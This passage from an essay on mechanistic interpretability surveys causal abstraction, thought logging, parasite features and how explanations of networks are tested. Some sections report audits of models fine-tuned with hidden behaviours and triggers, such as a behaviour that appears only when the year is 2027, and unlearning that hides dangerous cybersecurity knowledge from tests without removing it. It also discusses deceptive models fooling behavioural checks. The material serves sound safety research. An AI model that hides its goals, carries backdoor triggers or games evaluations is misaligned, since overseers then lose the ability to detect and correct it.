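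These results are hard to explain if the models only retrieved stored cases. The Othello result is more impressive, since the colour model was still wrong almost two-thirds of the time. But it is stronger evidence against a table of whole games than against a large collection of small rules, each for a particular arrangement of a few discs, because the same small arrangements also occur in the missing quarter of the game tree.

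Yetman considers a similar defence of the sceptics, which replaces exact retrieval with approximate retrieval. A translator that sorts words by pairs of letters might put the unfamiliar word "kitty" with "kitten" and translate both as *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a system compares its input with stored representations of letter patterns, so it still uses representations. Yetman responds similarly to the writer Ted Chiang's description of a language model as a blurry JPEG of the web, arguing that a system can compress text and also form representations of it.

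This is correct on Yetman's definition, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because sceptics can accept that a model represents pairs of letters and still doubt that it represents a board. The useful question is then how general the model's representations are. Yetman does not think behavioural tests are decisive even on the original question, and defends experiments on models' internal states.

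### Beliefs and goals as the vocabulary

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that researchers should look inside AI systems, but wants them to describe what they find in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. He proposes "thought logging" as a concrete challenge. A thought logger would take the facts about a system's algorithm, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes as they change. A more ambitious version would also log the mechanism responsible for each attitude.

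Such a log would record how the model treats a claim and what it is trying to do, which lists of features leave out. In the attribution graph for the Dallas question, the active features included "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Those labels don't show whether the model believes that Dallas is in Texas, is considering whether it might be, or is writing a story in which it is. They also don't show the model's goal, which is often what people most want to know. Nanda worried that harmless-looking neurons might together form a harmful plan, and a good thought log would list that plan.

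Ramsey and colleagues would object that a network may have no separate beliefs to log. Chalmers's proposal can meet this objection, because the logger looks at the whole system and doesn't have to find a component for each entry. It could also log the chess program's belief about its queen. But then it is less clear what would make an entry true. If entries only have to predict behaviour, many different logs may be acceptable. For example, a skater heading for the middle of the lake might believe the ice is thick and want to cross, or believe it is thin and want to fall in. Similarly, a model that makes a false statement might be mistaken or might be trying to deceive.

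Observing more behaviour usually helps. For example, one could ask the skater to bet on the thickness of the ice. This is less reliable with a system that has a reason to hide its goals, because it may act to maintain a false impression. Evidence about mechanisms could then decide between the logs, for instance by showing that the model had worked out the true answer before it gave the false one. A thought logger would therefore probably depend on information about features, neurons or circuits, even though its entries leave them out. Nobody has a complete thought logger even for people, whose attitudes we infer mostly from their behaviour.

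### The case for working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are more critical of research on small parts. They argue that the field rests on a mistaken assumption, and that years of effort have therefore given little insight into how AI systems behave. They would study networks from the top down, starting with large-scale properties rather than neurons and circuits. Scientists often study complex systems this way. Weather forecasters, for example, use pressure and temperature rather than following individual molecules.

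The largest Gemma 3 model gives this argument some support, because its neuron descriptions would run to nearly three million words for each token, and nobody will understand a whole model by reading that much.

Their other evidence is weaker. They mention that Google DeepMind had reduced the priority of mechanistic interpretability in March 2025, but the version of the article on the AI Frontiers website says only that researchers there had given sparse autoencoders lower priority. Researchers can give up on one tool and still look for parts. A few months later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that technical progress was very fast and the number of successes was growing quickly, though researchers in the field were used to scepticism and dismissal. Arora and colleagues' work on agreement circuits came later still.

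The comparison with weather is also limited because forecasters can ignore single molecules, whose effects average out, but the effects of single neurons in a network may not. A model could behave normally on almost every input and do something very different when the input contains one rare phrase, and a summary of the model's large-scale properties could easily miss this.

A top-down study can also use more than behavioural evidence. Han and colleagues started from four broad domains, then disabled neurons to see whether the domains were real.

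### Neurons against trained tools

In the second part of their study, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons help with practical safety tasks. The tests give a rare comparison of different vocabularies on the same tasks. They picked neurons using the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description and its J-lens readout. The neurons themselves needed no extra training or labelled examples.

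A neuron can serve as a detector if we flag every text that makes it fire strongly enough. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. People decide what counts as "harmful text", and a classifier learns their boundary directly from the labels. The network may have neurons for poisons, threats and stolen passwords without having one that follows that boundary exactly, so the result doesn't show that neurons are the wrong units for describing the network. For someone who has good labels and only needs to detect harmful text, a classifier is probably the better choice.

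Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as adding vectors that researchers had trained for the purpose. Using neurons is useful because nobody has to collect examples first, but successful steering is weak evidence about how the model produces the behaviour on its own.

The third task was to find hidden behaviours in models that someone had altered by further training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the details. The researchers used 68 altered models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean controls. Some had learned false facts. Others gave clues to a secret word but would never say it, even when someone guessed it correctly. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, which did not know what any of the models had learned. It examined each of the 58 three times with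 each of three sets of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviour correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus pushing the model further in the direction that training had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

Behaviour alone was enough in two of the five audits, but it failed completely when the behaviour never appeared. One model would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and none of the audit's prompts mentioned that year. With the neuron readings, the auditor identified this behaviour all three times. Shone and Dunlap think such readings help because further training mostly reuses neurons whose roles were already settled, so their old descriptions still apply.

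The neurons' own contribution is harder to measure. The larger gain, 21 percentage points, came from the direction of greatest change, which is not a neuron. Neurons then added 14 points, but might have added more or less if they had been added first. The percentages also cover only models that had something hidden in them, so they don't measure how often each auditor wrongly flagged a clean model. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged whether the answers were correct, though it had descriptions of the training to check them against. The neuron method compares an altered model with the original, so it would not work the same way on a model that acquired a hidden goal during its initial training and had no clean version.

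### Knowledge that seemed to be gone

Unlearning methods train a model to forget a dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities. Researchers commonly check whether this worked with a test such as WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. If the score falls to about 25%, which is what guessing among four answers would give, the model seems to have forgotten the subject.

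Shone and Dunlap examined public models given this training and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that 14 of the 23 models retained the answers to most of the questions the original model got right. The models still had what they needed to pass the test, but the training had made them fail it without any pretence on their part.

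A low score can therefore have at least two causes, and the wrong answers may look similar. In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap interfered with the neurons that a model used to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. According to 凤凰网, the model then named another Latin American author, Jorge Luis Borges. Someone who saw only this answer could not tell whether the model had lost the fact, had never learned it, or still had it but could not produce it.

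Ryle could accept all of this. On his view, a model that would give the right answer in some circumstances still has the knowledge, and the test didn't cover those circumstances. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) supports this reply, since it found that a wider range of behavioural tests can detect knowledge that standard tests miss. The unlearning results are a reason not to trust one narrow test, but they don't show that behaviour in general is a bad guide to what a model knows.

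But nobody can test a model's behaviour in every possible conversation, because there are too many, which is also why Block's table is impossible to build. Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, argue that researchers should also check a model's parameters for remaining knowledge. This provides a second kind of evidence, but it can also miss knowledge in a form that the tool was not designed to read. The other nine models in Shone and Dunlap's study may have lost the knowledge, or they may have kept some that the study could not detect.

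Infobae notes that the study did not measure whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, so the practical danger is unknown. It is also unclear whether unlearning could ever remove a subject cleanly. Shone and Dunlap tested 18 ordinary facts, and for 15 of them they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact. Some of those neurons probably help with other facts too. Shone and Dunlap suggest keeping dangerous information separate while a model is first trained, which would build in a division that training does not reliably produce by itself.

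## Testing whether a description matches the mechanism

The experiments so far mostly test one part of an account at a time, such as what excites a neuron or what fails when it is removed. To test a whole account, researchers can write it as an algorithm, change one step, make the matching change inside the network, and compare the outputs. If the outputs agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

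### Swapping one step of a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, so (1, 2, 3) gives 6. It might add the first two numbers and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both methods always give the right answer, so the network's outputs can't show which one it uses. A researcher may suspect that a particular site, such as a group of neurons, stores the intermediate sum. The researcher runs the network on a second input, (4, 5, 7), records the site's activations, and inserts them at the same site while the network processes (1, 2, 3). This is an interchange intervention, with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 7) as the source.

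If the site stores the sum of the first two numbers, it now holds 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it stores the sum of the last two, it holds 12, and the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. An output of 6 would suggest that the site doesn't matter for this sum. The choice of source matters because both accounts would predict 12 if the source were (4, 5, 6). Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of pairs where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

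An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching, but causal abstraction sets a higher standard. A large change in the output is not enough, because the algorithm has to predict what the new output will be. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i)).

Here Nᵢ is the network after an intervention i, τ translates the network's state into values for the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm A. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a definition in which each variable of the algorithm has its own block of the network's units. The blocks do not overlap, and some units may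 belong to none.

A block can be larger than one neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a small, hand-built network that checks whether two numbers are equal. One neuron computes φ(x₁ − x₂) and another computes φ(x₂ − x₁), where φ sets negative values to zero. For (5, 5) the activations are 0 and 0, and for (3, 5) they are 0 and 2. The first neuron has the same activation in both cases, so it can't represent "equal" by itself, but the pair can.

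In trained networks, variables often don't match neurons so neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe a search for the same kind of variable in a network trained to compare two pairs of objects. The researchers could not match it to any set of neurons, but they found it after rotating the layer's activations. They used distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation until the swaps produce the predicted outputs. Directions therefore described this variable in this network better than neurons did. But because the method trains its description to pass the test, it can also find descriptions that pass for the wrong reasons.

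### Systems with known parts

Researchers can check their methods on a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level from its overall logic to its transistors. They simulated the chip running three video games and disabled transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not the others. These transistors perform small general operations that the game's program happens to need, so the result does not show that they specialise in that game. The methods revealed patterns in the data but not the organisation that engineers had given the chip.

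Damage is more informative when a function has its own part. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. The ones that can't display video all have damaged video cards, so the neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video. This inference works because engineers built the card for one job, but it doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

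Researchers can test interpretability methods on transformers built to use a known mechanism. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so its users know which component performs each step. Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so for *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta and colleagues instead trained each network to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would. They also trained components outside the intended circuit not to affect the output. Researchers can then count how many of the circuit's true connections a method finds and how many false ones it adds.

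Mueller and colleagues included a network of this kind in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that otherwise uses ordinary language models. Methods that estimate each component's effect, or learn which components to keep, were best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search was best at locating an algorithm's variables, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the original coordinates of the activations. The comparison favours alignment search because researchers train it to find the variable being tested. A method that finds a built-in circuit may still fail on a network that nobody designed, where several descriptions may fit.

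### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search of the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. An algorithm could compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

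The researchers tried every way of deleting parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations that fit their activations, and found 45,543 consistent sets of labels, or about 536 per circuit. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms had matches that passed every interchange intervention, 159 in total.

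One set of activations can support several labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if "on" means above 0.5, and AND if "on" means above 1.5. Each label fits all four input combinations under its own threshold.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the number of circuits, which is mildly encouraging for language models because they use the same weights for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

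These counts probably make the problem look worse than it is. Some circuits may differ only by a spare connection, and XOR has only four basic inputs, so there are few tests that could expose a wrong description. Even so, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, much as learned dictionaries of different sizes can each be useful. That doesn't help someone who wants to know which intermediate steps the network takes.

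### Maps that fit any algorithm

Researchers have even more freedom when they can choose how to translate a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task if the translation can take any form.

The translation uses an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations as new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The map has to be reversible, so that researchers can swap one coordinate and convert the result back into activations. A rotation is a simple alignment map, but the theorem allows maps that scramble the activations in any reversible way. It assumes that:

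1. the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
2. no layer loses any information about the input;
3. every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
4. the network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order;
5. the network performs the task correctly.

The network that adds three numbers illustrates the proof. Because the map loses no information, it can give every coordinate a code that identifies the entire input. After the swap, one coordinate has the code for (4, 5, 7) and the others have the code for (1, 2, 3). This combination never occurs in normal use, so the map can convert it into any unused activations that make the network output 12. Another map can convert the same combination into activations that produce 13. Both accounts of the addition therefore pass, regardless of what the network actually does. Like Block's machine, each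 map stores the right responses in advance, in this case one for every swap.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached nearly perfect interchange-intervention accuracy even in models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so passing the test is not evidence that a network has learned the algorithm.

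One response is to allow only rotations. In the largest model, accuracy with a rotation rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own performance, as it should in a good test. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction assumes networks store variables linearly, and whether they do may be one of the things researchers want to find out.

Another response is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Some maps were also hard to learn. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map from a limited number of examples, or that the map will work on new ones.

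Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but distinguish between a system implementing an algorithm and the algorithm explaining the system. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child uses a general method for comparing pairs, they should also succeed with arrows once they can tell up from down. A map that stores the right responses for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect success with arrows. The reply is convincing because it requires the algorithm to predict something that was not used to construct the map.

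### Parasite features

Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions so that they look like one causal variable.

Suppose a toy network records a subject's gender as g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". A separate number, s, determines the verb: the network outputs "is" when s is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both nouns are singular, so s is −1 for each, and gender has no effect on the verb. A researcher could also describe the same state with the coordinates g and r = s − g. For "man", g is −1 and r is 0. If the researcher replaces g with its value for "woman" and leaves r unchanged, then s = r + g = 1, and the network outputs "are".

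Gender now seems to control the verb's number, although the network never uses it that way. This effect comes from the researcher's choice of coordinates, in which changing g while keeping r fixed also changes s. The false variable would still pass both halves of Craver's test for parts of a mechanism, since changing the noun changes g, and changing g in these coordinates changes the verb.

The researchers found a real case in Pythia-1b, where a linear map made the gender of a singular subject control the number of the verb. This clearly isn't a rule of English grammar. Their other example is more worrying because it looks plausible. Someone who adds 27 and 64 gets 11 from the last digits and carries a one, which makes the answer 91. If a model stores the carry as a variable, replacing it with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer to 81.

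Earlier researchers had proposed such a variable but couldn't find it in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found an apparent match with a slightly more flexible linear map, but further checks suggested that it was a parasite:

- In the map's coordinates, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine subject–verb agreement, the corresponding directions could line up.
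- Removing both directions left the model's accuracy on addition at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally. About 45% of random two-digit sums involve a carry, so losing a variable that the model needed should have done much more damage.
- The same method could use the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no ordinary method of addition would require.

The removal experiment isn't conclusive by itself, because networks sometimes compensate for missing parts. Together, the checks make a strong case against this particular variable, but they don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since it might store one in a form that a linear map can't find.

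### When criteria conflict

Because wrong descriptions can pass any single test, researchers use several criteria. Each has its own weakness:

| Criterion | Requirement | What could meet it without explaining much |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The chosen parts reproduce the network's behaviour | A copy of the whole network |
| Completeness | The parts left out don't contribute | A copy of the whole network |
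| Minimality | Every chosen part is needed | One of many small circuits for XOR |
| Description length | The account is short, including its definitions and exceptions | A label for a neuron that affects nothing |
| Prediction of new interventions | The account predicts experiments that nobody used to build it | An account tested only on similar experiments |
| Usefulness | The account helps people detect or change a behaviour | A steering vector that the network never uses itself |

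Faithfulness and usefulness can conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, but not a very useful one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, similarly point out that a map with all the detail of the world would be as large as the world.

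Minimality and completeness conflict when a network has a backup component. Suppose neurons A and B both detect plural subjects, and the network outputs "are" if either one fires. A circuit with only A is faithful and minimal, but it is incomplete because B can produce "are" on its own. A circuit with both neurons is complete but not minimal, since removing either one doesn't change the output. A researcher could choose one neuron to describe normal operation briefly, but needs to know about both to stop the network from producing "are".

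Brains also have backups. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a region in one half of the brain, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity didn't recover before the mice had to move. Either half could apparently restore the other, which researchers would have missed if they had only silenced one at a time.

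A short description can also be better than a more faithful one. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly except for (1, 1, 1), where it outputs 4. "It adds, except for this input" fits every case, but "it adds" is shorter and lets us call the 4 an error. Geiger and colleagues argue that we may need to prefer a slightly inaccurate algorithm if we want to say that a network has misrepresented something. But if the network controls a machine that often receives (1, 1, 1), the exception is the most important part of the description.

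No single ranking of the criteria suits every purpose, but correctly predicting the results of new interventions deserves particular weight as evidence about a mechanism. Researchers can search for small circuits or train a map until it passes a familiar test, but it is harder to fit an account to an experiment that nobody has thought of yet. In the addition example, researchers could take the sum of the first two numbers from (4, 5, 7) and the third number from (2, 2, 9). If the network stores these separately, it should answer 9 + 9 = 18. A map fitted only to single swaps might fail this test.

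### What a claim about a component has to state

The claim "These neurons encode plurality" could mean that someone can read plurality from the neurons, that changing them changes the verb, or that a particular sentence would have had a different verb without them. Each meaning requires different evidence. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) therefore want researchers to state the quantity they are trying to measure, the interventions that define it, and the rival explanations their evidence can't rule out.

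Whether we can tell rival explanations apart depends on the available experiments. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, both labels for the made-up XOR neuron fit its natural activations, but setting the neuron to a value it rarely takes could show where the next layer's threshold lies.

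Testing the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b involves patching its parts from the partner sentence and measuring the average change in the agreement gap. The result shows that changing these parts is enough to shift the verb on average, but not that they are necessary for any particular sentence.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That proportion depends on how readers interpret words like "encodes", so it measures the risk of misunderstanding more than the number of false claims.

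Researchers also have to state which inputs a claim covers. "Subject–verb agreement" is too broad a description of the Pythia-1b circuit, because adding an adverb could make the circuit fail. Some researchers, including Nanda, would judge interpretability mainly by success on practical tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the stand-in task but fail on the real one. For example, a deception detector might pass every test because it responds to the style of the test questions.

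*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends also treating the choice of component as a hypothesis and testing it by checking the levels above and below. After finding a neuron that responds to plurals, researchers can check whether the rest of the layer still carries that information without it. After finding a direction, they can check whether a few neurons are enough to account for it.

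Finally, a claim should specify what the component does, because an effect on behaviour can have several causes. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change seems to disrupt other circuits that can manage without the region. Ablating a neuron in an AI system could similarly disrupt other components, misleading researchers about what the neuron does.

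The claim that "Llama 3.1 8B stores the carry in these two directions at layer 20" would be testable if it included several predictions. Setting the carry to zero should lower the tens digit by one, including in longer sums and in sums written out in words. Removing the directions should disrupt sums with a carry and leave the others mostly intact. Editing the directions should not work equally well for changing answers by seven. The variable that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found passed the swap test on two-digit sums, but removing it barely impaired the model's addition.
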